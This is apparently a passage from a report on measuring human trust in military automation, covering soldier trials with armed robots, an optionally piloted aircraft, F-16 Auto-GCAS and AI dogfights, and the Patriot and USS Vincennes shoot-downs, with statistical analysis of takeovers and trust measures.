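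The Patriot example shows that overtrust can lead to deaths, but not that a questionnaire would have revealed the overtrust in time. The system had a good record against missiles, so high trust scores from its crews might have looked justified. A better reason to measure trust is that if it rises while the detection rate holds steady, testers may have early warning that the rate will fall. This works only if trust scores predict later detection, and none of these experiments followed operators long enough to find out. A test team could check by recording trust at the end of a trial, staging an unexpected failure some months later, and seeing whether the operators with the highest scores were more likely to miss it.

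Until someone does this, testers have good reason to record trust to help explain results, but little reason to set a pass mark for it.

### What a tester can claim from each measure

| Measure | A claim it supports | What a stronger claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Crews reported more trust with one display than with another | Evidence that scores predict detection in service |
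| Approval rate | Crews accepted this share of proposals under this workload | A record of which proposals were right |
| Log of checks and takeovers | Crews checked this share of proposals and took over this often | The orders, workload and reasons behind those actions |
| Detection and wrong-override rates | Crews caught this share of staged failures and rejected this share of correct proposals | Failures as hard to spot as real ones, and crews with long experience |
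| Gaze or heart rate | The signal differed between these conditions | A model that beats the base rate for people it has not seen |

To conclude that a crew overtrusts the drone, a tester also has to ask the crew how many of the drone's proposals they expect to be wrong and compare their answer with its record in the same conditions.

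## Trials with soldiers and pilots using real systems

Soldiers on a firing range and pilots in an aircraft know that their actions could hurt someone, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments. Their machines also break down more often than simulated drones do. Four programmes have studied trust in these conditions, using armed robots, a light aeroplane that flies itself, a safety system on the F-16 fighter, and an F-16 that AI software flew in mock dogfights.

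### Soldiers with armed robots and drones

In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy and that people trust them appropriately. An Army laboratory took on the weapons part of this work. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The main weapons were an armed four-legged robot and a drone that drops munitions.

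| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots and then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems in use, handled the equipment and heard why failures happened | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used simulated versions of the drone and the quadruped | After the session |
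| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | For 11 soldiers in one platoon: before and after training, and after two sets of missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used the quadruped and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from the drone (18 soldiers) or practised with the armed quadruped (6) | Before and after training, and after using the weapon |

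The 11 platoon soldiers provided the closest thing to a record of trust over time, since they rated the drone four times, starting before they had learned to use it. The researchers also designed the virtual environment to include mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in the war game and the mock battles, so the failures there were probably more realistic than invented ones.

The live-fire event came the closest of the six to a controlled experiment. The researchers divided the drone users into three groups, which had different levels of success with the drone. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The quadruped malfunctioned too, before the planned live fire at fixed targets, and only four of its six users could align its sights and complete a round of practice.

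Mezzacappa and colleagues regard the broken drones as important evidence about trust, since soldiers have good reason not to rely on a weapon that keeps breaking. But the breakages make the three groups harder to compare, because a soldier who had seen the drone hit its targets might still have given it a low rating after it broke, whether or not he trusted its software.

The team also wrote a new questionnaire, because existing trust scales came mostly from studies of civilians or inexperienced military personnel. To see what it measured, they ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. They used answers from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the integration event, and found four groups. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared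 with a soldier. The fourth, oddly, consisted of favourable statements about trust but had negative loadings. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They partly blamed confusing questions, including some that asked about two things at once.

Negative loadings alone are not necessarily a fault, because an analyst can reverse all the signs of a factor without changing how well it fits the data. The result would be more troubling if soldiers who agreed with the favourable statements also tended to call the device dangerous, but the paper doesn't report the correlations between factors that would show whether they did. The three events had only 67 participants, so another group of soldiers might have produced different factors.

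The questionnaire's wording may also have made soldiers look less trusting than they were. Soldiers chose between the AI and a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, for tasks such as protecting a flank. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues' (2025) *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, a companion survey of more than 130 soldiers, found that respondents expected autonomous weapons to be useful but did not see them as teammates. A soldier willing to rely on the quadruped as equipment might therefore still choose a person for every task.

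The companion survey also suggests that testers cannot set a confidence threshold just by asking soldiers for a number. When 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output, the average was between 70 and 80 per cent. In written answers, however, respondents wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent. If an AI's confidence scores are accurate, a quarter of the targets it rates at 75 per cent will be wrong. The difference may be partly because the 22 soldiers gave figures for several stages of an attack, and a mistake matters less when a soldier is only deciding where to look.

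Respondents, particularly decision-makers, asked for direct experience of the weapon in many different and adverse conditions, and after that for accounts from soldiers who had used it in such conditions. They also wanted test results from disinterested third parties. A test report can therefore inform soldiers' trust, but it may influence them less than a colleague's account of a drone that broke.

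Neither 2025 paper gives trust scores for any of the six events, and the CaTE paper describes the data as still under analysis. In *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a March 2025 presentation, Mezzacappa lists only two of the four factors and plans further work on override functions and targeting displays. The programme has so far shown how researchers can collect trust data during realistic exercises, but not how much soldiers trusted these weapons or whether they were right to. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) combined trust data with live-fire performance for crews in 2020 gunnery exercises with armed robotic vehicles.

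### Trust during a flight

The Canadian company Ribbit fitted a two-seat light aeroplane with software that can taxi, take off, fly a route and land. A safety pilot on board can switch the software off and fly by hand, and when nobody is on board a pilot on the ground can take over. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 to trace how trust changed within a flight. Three test engineers and two test pilots reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from the tests and rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated how much trust they had needed at each moment to leave the software in control.

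The pilot needed very little trust in the software while the aircraft taxied, since it was moving slowly and little could go wrong. More trust was needed during the take-off run and early climb, when the pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch, and less once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. Landing required the most trust. The pilot's actual trust changed most during the long middle part of the flight, growing slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot.

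These ratings suggest that an operator may take over even though her trust in the system hasn't fallen, because a more dangerous task requires more trust. Similarly, a drone operator who accepts a camera route but rejects a strike proposal may trust the drone equally both times. In Gao and Lee's mathematical model, by contrast, the threshold for taking over is fixed, while trust and self-confidence vary.

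Some takeovers had little to do with safety. Test pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. Wang and colleagues argue that this impatience raised the threshold for trust, but a simpler explanation is that the pilots wanted to reach the runway sooner. The pilots also tolerated larger and faster oscillations when they flew certain test manoeuvres themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

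The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded trust during the flights. The participants inferred it afterwards from evidence such as when the pilot had disengaged the software and how he had held his hands. The resulting curves show trust below the threshold when the pilot took over, but the participants already knew about the takeovers when they rated trust, so the curves do not test the theory that low trust causes takeovers. The participants also knew how each flight had ended, which may have changed how they remembered a worrying moment. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, so the company was largely studying trust in its own product.

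The videos are more reliable than the ratings. A pilot with his hand over the switch can react faster than one with his hands in his lap, whatever he later reports about his trust. If testers measure reaction times only during take-offs and landings, they will be measuring pilots who are already prepared to act. Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies use quantitative measures of trust and repeatable manoeuvres. Collecting each rating before the participant knows how the manoeuvre turned out would remove much of the hindsight bias.

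### An F-16 that pulls itself out of a dive

A pilot who is disoriented or has lost consciousness from g-forces can fly a sound aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is designed to prevent such crashes by taking control from the pilot for a few seconds. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the Air Force integrated it into the fleet in September 2014, after decades of development. Pilots had fiercely resisted it despite its potential to save their lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of air-safety slides.

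Auto-GCAS uses the aircraft's sensors and terrain data to predict a collision. It calculates the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. When that moment is 1.5 seconds away, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

Earlier systems used height above the ground to define when an intervention would be a nuisance. A system that intervened at 150 metres would interrupt a pilot deliberately flying level at 100 metres, yet leave a pilot diving at 250 metres per second only 0.6 seconds before impact. Measuring the time left to recover avoids both problems.

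*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots helped to set the point at which the system intervenes. The pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers used these results to find how long the system had to wait before intervening so that pilots would not find it a nuisance.

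The designers had three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off. The designers expected it to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Suppose a version that intervened earlier could prevent 99 per cent, but annoyed pilots into switching it off on one flight in ten. If crashes were equally likely on all flights, that version would prevent only about 89 per cent.

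Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose answers supported the designers' priorities. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the familiar recovery manoeuvre, and a display of two chevrons that moved towards each other as an intervention approached.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports on the same project. Eleven pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph where a diagonal line represented perfect calibration. They tended to start well below the line and finish slightly below it, which Koltai and colleagues interpret as healthy scepticism. However, the graph compared trust with how capable the pilots *believed* the system was, so a pilot who greatly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly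 would still have put his mark on the line. The graph therefore shows that pilots' trust came closer to matching their beliefs, but not that those beliefs were accurate.

The interviews also revealed a possible drawback. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably. Some pilots worried that other pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close they could get to the ground, while others wanted the chevrons displayed because they gave a pilot time to pull up himself. Pilots from developmental testing typically wanted the chevrons off by default, and those from operational testing wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to settle the question by comparing how low pilots flew with and without the chevrons.

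Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and also found that the chevrons could change how they flew in service. The pilots received the system well, and Ho and colleagues judged that they trusted it appropriately. Its record of saving lives increased their trust, and its interventions did not damage its reputation. Pilots tended to blame faults on the hardware, which may have protected their trust in the software. Blaming the hardware is reasonable if it was at fault, but the same habit could hide a software error.

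The count of saves grew after the system entered service. The ASASI slides, cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves, and Defence Blog reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under g-forces and survived because the system pulled his F-16 away from the ground. Stories like this give pilots a good reason to leave the system on, but they provide little information about how often it intervenes when it shouldn't or whether pilots are taking more risks because of it.

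*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, found that pilots who considered Auto-GCAS useful were much more likely to use it. The survey does not establish which came first, since pilots may also come to see a system as useful because they use it. Reputation could also work against the system. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, although the aircraft had not been fitted with it.

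### Dogfights with an AI pilot

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took automation of the F-16 much further in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The test aircraft was the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that software can fly. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that ACE's software moved from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights with AI in December 2022, shared between ACE and one of the laboratory's own programmes. In 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and DARPA continued testing autonomous combat manoeuvres in 2024.

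*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that ACE aimed partly to build airmen's trust that autonomous technology can perform safely and reliably. Officials described the results as impressive, but Breaking Defense (2024) reported that they withheld details such as the AI's win-loss ratio for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore know more about how safely the AI flew than how well it fought, and trusting it not to crash does not by itself give a pilot reason to trust it in combat.

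The contractor SoarTech measured pilots' trust for the programme. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that SoarTech modelled trust from pilots' interactions with the system and from physiological data. SoarTech calls its methods ready for operational use, but this is the company's own assessment. An independent check would test whether the modelled trust predicted when pilots took control, using pilots whose data were not used to build the model.

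The dogfights could not have provided that check. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights without a takeover. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software, the true takeover rate could be as high as about 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence.

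The pilots' restraint is also an imperfect measure of their trust in the AI, because the X-62A had automatic safety trips that could disconnect the software without waiting for the pilot. William Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the trips protected the aircraft very well and that no test was riskier than normal flight in an F-16. A pilot who trusted the trips could leave the AI in control even if he thought poorly of it. To judge how often the AI came close to trouble, testers need to count automatic disconnections as well as the pilots' own.

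Safety pilots also have an easier monitoring task than many pilots would have in service, because their job is to watch the AI, while combat pilots would let it fly so that they could do other work. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to help pilots divide their attention between an autopilot and their other tasks. Other tasks weaken monitoring, so the vigilance of safety pilots is a poor guide to how vigilant pilots would be while also managing a battle.

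### What takeovers hide

When a safety pilot takes over, testers cannot see what the software would have done. Suppose an aircraft like Ribbit's makes 1,000 automatic landings and drifts far from the runway's centre in 40 of them. If the pilot never took over, the software would correct 30 of these drifts and the aircraft would run off the runway in the other 10, so the true failure rate is 1 per cent.

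In an example with invented figures, a cautious pilot takes over in all 40 cases. A relaxed pilot waits to see what happens and takes over in only 12, including all 10 in which the aircraft would have left the runway. Both pilots save the aircraft every time.

| | Cautious pilot | Relaxed pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 40 | 12 |
| Accidents | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate if testers count every takeover as a failure | 4% | 1.2% |
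| Failure rate if testers leave out landings with a takeover | 0% | 0% |
| Drifts that a log of takeovers omits | 0 | 28 |

With the cautious pilot, testers know only that the failure rate in these landings was between 0 and 4 per cent. Leaving out the landings he interrupted would not make the estimate more accurate, because he interrupted the ones that looked dangerous. Statisticians call this informative censoring, meaning that the reason an observation is missing is related to what it would have shown.

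The relaxed pilot's log gives a more accurate failure rate but leaves out evidence of danger. It omits 28 landings in which the aircraft drifted and then corrected itself, although the aircraft may have come within a metre of the edge in some of them. It also doesn't show how much time he had to spare when he saved the other 12. If he had less than half a second in six of them, a service pilot who reacted half a second later would have had six accidents.

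The number of takeovers can also change because the pilot becomes more or less cautious, even if the aircraft stays the same. If a pilot is cautious at the start of a test campaign and relaxed by the end, takeovers might fall, for example, from 40 to 12 per thousand landings. A manager who saw only those figures might conclude that the engineers had removed more than two-thirds of the software's faults. After a frightening landing, the pilot may become cautious again and take over more often, and the software will appear to have got worse.

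Testers can reduce these problems by recording the aircraft's distance from the centre line during every landing, whether or not the pilot intervenes. They can also agree beforehand on a distance at which every pilot should take over. Pilots must remain free to take over sooner, but testers can record those early takeovers separately, with the reason for each. A takeover by a pilot who was impatient with the taxiing speed would then not be counted as a dangerous event.

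Engineers could also recreate each takeover in a simulator and let the software continue. Ribbit's test programme had some of what this requires, because it recorded the aircraft's state, used flight data to model how the aircraft moves, and flew its tests in simulation first. The results would depend on the simulator's accuracy, which may be lowest in the strong crosswind or other unusual conditions that made the pilot take over.

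Auto-GCAS is the reverse case, in which a machine takes over from a person. If the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving, an automatic recovery is strong evidence that the system prevented a crash. The evidence is weaker if the pilot is awake, because he might have pulled up in the remaining 1.5 seconds.

### How much a small trial can establish

Small trials are good at finding common problems. If a display confuses one crew in five, a trial with ten crews has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one crew that it confuses. A single pilot who flies lower because of Auto-GCAS is enough to show that the system can lead pilots to take more risk. But a trial with 15 pilots has only a 14 per cent chance of including someone with a habit found in one pilot in a hundred, and across a large fleet that habit could still cause accidents.

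Small trials are much worse at measuring how common a problem is. Three of the 15 Auto-GCAS test pilots (20 per cent) expected to fly differently. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of F-16 pilots, the true figure could have been from about 4 to 48 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The interviewees were not a random sample, and recruiting more test pilots would not solve that problem. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped to develop the system may have viewed it too favourably. But test pilots said they were trained to be sceptical of new automation, so they may also have been slower than service pilots to overtrust it. The interviews do not show which of these opposing biases was larger.

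When a trial uses carefully chosen soldiers, a failure is stronger evidence against the system than a success is in its favour. A drone that breaks in their hands will probably break in the hands of ordinary soldiers too. But even if the chosen soldiers catch nearly all of the drone's wrong proposals, ordinary crews may not.

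## Military accident investigations: the Patriot shoot-downs and the Aegis comparison

A trial with a few dozen people will probably miss a fault that appears once in thousands of flights. Wartime use can expose it, and investigators then have to determine the machine's output, what its operators knew and what else went wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

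Patriot's software sorts each radar track into a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that attacks radars). It uses the track's flight profile and other signs, including identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes an operator can abort the missile in flight.

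### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

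Several protections failed that night.

| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the descending Tornado fitted them |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the aircrew did not know about |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
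| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Return route | The planners' procedures did not allow for the positions and range of Patriot batteries |
| Time to reconsider | Doctrine taught crews to engage early, though the software would probably have reclassified the track if they had waited |

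Some of these failures were connected. Poor communications deprived the crew of a wider picture of the airspace, and investigators thought the same problem might have made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes. Suppose batteries lack communications in one deployment in 20 and lack codes in one in 20. If the problems are unrelated, both occur in one deployment in 400, but if missing communications always mean missing codes, both occur in one in 20. In the second case, a tester who multiplied the two rates would underestimate the risk of both occurring by a factor of 20.

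It is less clear that loading the Mode 1 codes would have saved this aircraft. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF signal during its mission. If the power failure had disabled every IFF mode, loading the codes would have made no difference.

American and British investigators stressed different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British inquiry also found a fault in the transponder but listed seven other contributory factors, including Patriot's doctrine and training. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation alone was probably enough to cause the shoot-down. The British findings contradict this, since a Mode 4 reply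 would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that Patriot units put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

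Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses gives a different account in a 2019 report quoted by Brookings. He writes that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Kahn and colleagues likewise write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If Lewis is right, the operator showed automation bias, and training him to check the track might have helped. If Hawley is right, nobody approved a shot, and the tactical director needed a control that readied the system without firing. Both men were close to the evidence. Hawley worked on the Army's later review, and Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense that examined Patriot's performance in the war.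 The board's public summary doesn't settle the matter, and in it the board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. The order reduced reliance on the system to almost nothing, regardless of whether crews trusted it. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

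### What the Army already knew

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where tracks were more numerous and ambiguous. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley took part in suggested that the automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual situations involving aircraft. The Army's first guidance therefore told crews not to use that mode.

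This policy changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to control each step of an engagement. The Army emerged from the war confident, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, note that the Army's confidence may have rested on a poor record. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the success rate below 9 per cent.

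In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against uncritical use of the automatic mode, but it did not persuade the Army's developers and trainers. He says that operational tests after the Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incident as in 2003, but he does not say how many. According to Bode and Watts, the Army knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, kept promising a technical fix, and did not make the weakness clear to operators. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

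Testing had exposed both weaknesses, but the crews went to war without a remedy for either. Hawley partly blames the Pentagon's acquisition process, which leaves most serious evaluation to formal tests near the end of development, when a redesign would take too long and cost too much.

The war also differed from the conditions for which the Army had designed Patriot. The system's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. Crews therefore had good reason to trust Patriot to hit missiles, but this record was little evidence of its ability to tell missiles from aircraft.

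Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. That was about one error for every 20,000 coalition flights. If testers had flown 1,000 friendly sorties in identical conditions, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a shoot-down. False and misclassified tracks were more common. Bode and Watts quote a reporter embedded with Patriot batteries who described crews seeing spurious ballistic missiles and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. On 25 March a Patriot radar also locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. A test that counted every misclassified track could have revealed the danger in far fewer flights than one that counted only wrongful launches.

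### Training and the job of monitoring

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the shoot-downs. He was worried about crews' lack of vigilance and their "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley describes the review in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). His team read documents, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train and operate.

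The team reported two main problems. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to supervise the rest ("undisciplined automation"), and crews had relied on the system too much ("automation misuse"). These match the abuse and misuse of automation that Parasuraman and Riley described. The team traced the crews' overreliance to earlier decisions by developers, testers, trainers and commanders, and found that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

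Hawley notes that after 1991, as Patriot became more automated, the Army gave operators less training and used less experienced crews. The 22-year-old lieutenant who decided to fire on the Tornado had just finished training, according to a book that Bode and Watts cite. The Ministry of Defence nevertheless called the crew fully trained, which suggests that the Army's training standard was the problem. The crew had practised against generic threats, but not specifically against Iraqi ones or false alarms. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote drills over critical thinking.

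Hawley wants crews to practise difficult cases until they know when Patriot is likely to be wrong. He estimates that basic competence takes several years of full-time work, and objects that the Army moves people to other jobs too soon. His team tested this kind of training with soldiers from a Patriot unit, and he reports positive results but gives no scores. The Army then let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to change how instructors taught.

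Hawley's second argument is that people are very bad at monitoring automation, however important the task. Vane described a Patriot operator's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Laboratory experiments support Hawley's argument by showing that when a machine performs steadily, people who have other tasks often miss its failures.

Poor monitoring does not explain the Tornado shoot-down very well. The crew noticed the track, checked its IFF and made a decision within about a minute. But they did not know how the software could go wrong, and they lacked information from outside the battery. Greater alertness would not have fixed either problem, though training might have taught them how the software could fail.

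The two arguments also partly conflict. If people cannot stay vigilant for long, better training will help them only after something has caught their attention. Hawley admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He still supports such weapons where people would react too slowly, as in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

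Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before launch. On Hawley's account, it would have prevented the launch that destroyed the F/A-18 until an operator consented. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down chose to fire. Brookings cites a later Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The rule for aircraft would not apply if Patriot misclassified another Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

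Drawing on the Army Research Laboratory's work, Hawley also argues that testers should test the crewed system within its organisation, because testing equipment alone gives a misleading picture of performance. After 2003, operational tests of upgraded Patriot software still produced similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script. A crew that has rehearsed every event in a trial may score well even if it cannot recognise a new kind of false track.

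### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system for ships. Both can identify a threat and fire at it without human action. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy prefers human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias through its doctrine, staffing and training.

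The comparison is plausible but does not isolate the effect of organisation. Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic functions, for example to send IFF signals or remove false tracks, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The Navy's caution may therefore be partly due to Aegis's design. Kahn and colleagues also do not report how many friendly aircraft each system tracked, so readers cannot tell from their comparison which service made fewer mistakes per friendly aircraft.

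Their evidence of the Navy's scepticism includes a 1991 training manual, which warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. But the manual also requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A crew following that instruction could have shot down the Tornado too.

A harder test of the contrast between Patriot and Aegis is the case of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Bode and Watts reconstruct the events partly from the Pentagon's investigation. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10.47. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, sent warnings that it did not answer, and told the captain it was descending towards them. He decided to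 fire at 10.51.

The airliner was climbing, and Aegis had the correct altitude. The mistaken belief that it was descending seems to have come partly from the way the system numbered its tracks. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, and the captain did not know about the change. The number 4474 now belonged to a US Navy aircraft descending to land on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft.

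Some analysts treat the Vincennes shoot-down as a case of undertrust, in which people ignored a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew did not seem to recognise this. But the Pentagon investigation, as Bode and Watts quote it, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that judgement to people. If so, the crew had no civilian label to reject. And if someone relied on the altitude shown for the wrong track, they trusted accurate data about a different aircraft.

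The Vincennes incident shows that a Navy crew could make a fatal mistake while people, not software, controlled the decision. It is weaker evidence on whether a sceptical culture protects against such mistakes, because the manual that Kahn and colleagues cite appeared three years later. It was also the first combat operation by an Aegis cruiser, and some senior members of the crew were reportedly uncomfortable with the computerised system.

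The nearby frigate USS Sides had no Aegis system but received the same radar data through a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The comparison suggests that judgement and circumstances mattered, but two ships are too few to determine how much of the difference came from the gunboat battle, the displays or the captains.

Holding fire can also get a crew killed. A year earlier, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi fighter for an hour without engaging it, and the fighter fired two missiles that killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its commanders more freedom to shoot. Montgomery (2019) argues in *Trust in the Machine* for greater reliance on automation, using a fictional attack on an Aegis destroyer. The ship needs human permission to fire, and its interceptors have only begun to climb when the enemy missiles strike. The scenario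 illustrates the danger of delay but provides no evidence of how often Aegis would fire correctly on its own.

### Whether automation bias blames the wrong people

Bode and Watts argue that talk of human error diverts attention from the design of air defence systems. In their view, automation has left operators with small but impossibly complex roles. An operator must spot a rare mistake in seconds without knowing how the software reached its answer, and is blamed if they miss it. The term "automation bias" can also divert attention from design, because it describes a fault in the operator's thinking.

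The objection is persuasive in the Tornado case, because the crew had no obvious contrary evidence to ignore. The lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but Patriot's software had already used it to classify the track. The crew was therefore counting the same evidence twice, and apparently nobody had trained them to notice this.

The crew's decision might have been reasonable given what they knew. Suppose that a real anti-radiation missile would kill four people at the battery if the crew held fire, and that firing at a friendly aircraft would kill two. If p is the probability that the track is a real missile, firing reduces expected deaths when 4p > 2(1 − p), which means p is above one third. To say that the crew overtrusted Patriot, an investigator would need to know what share of the tracks it labeled as anti-radiation missiles in Iraq were real. With thousands of friendly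 flights overhead, that share may have been well below one third, but the crew had no such figure.

Hawley agrees with much of this. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought this unfair. The board claimed there had been enough evidence to abort, which he called an obvious example of hindsight bias. His team did use the phrase "automation misuse on the part of Patriot crews", but they were describing what crews had learned to do rather than accusing them of negligence.

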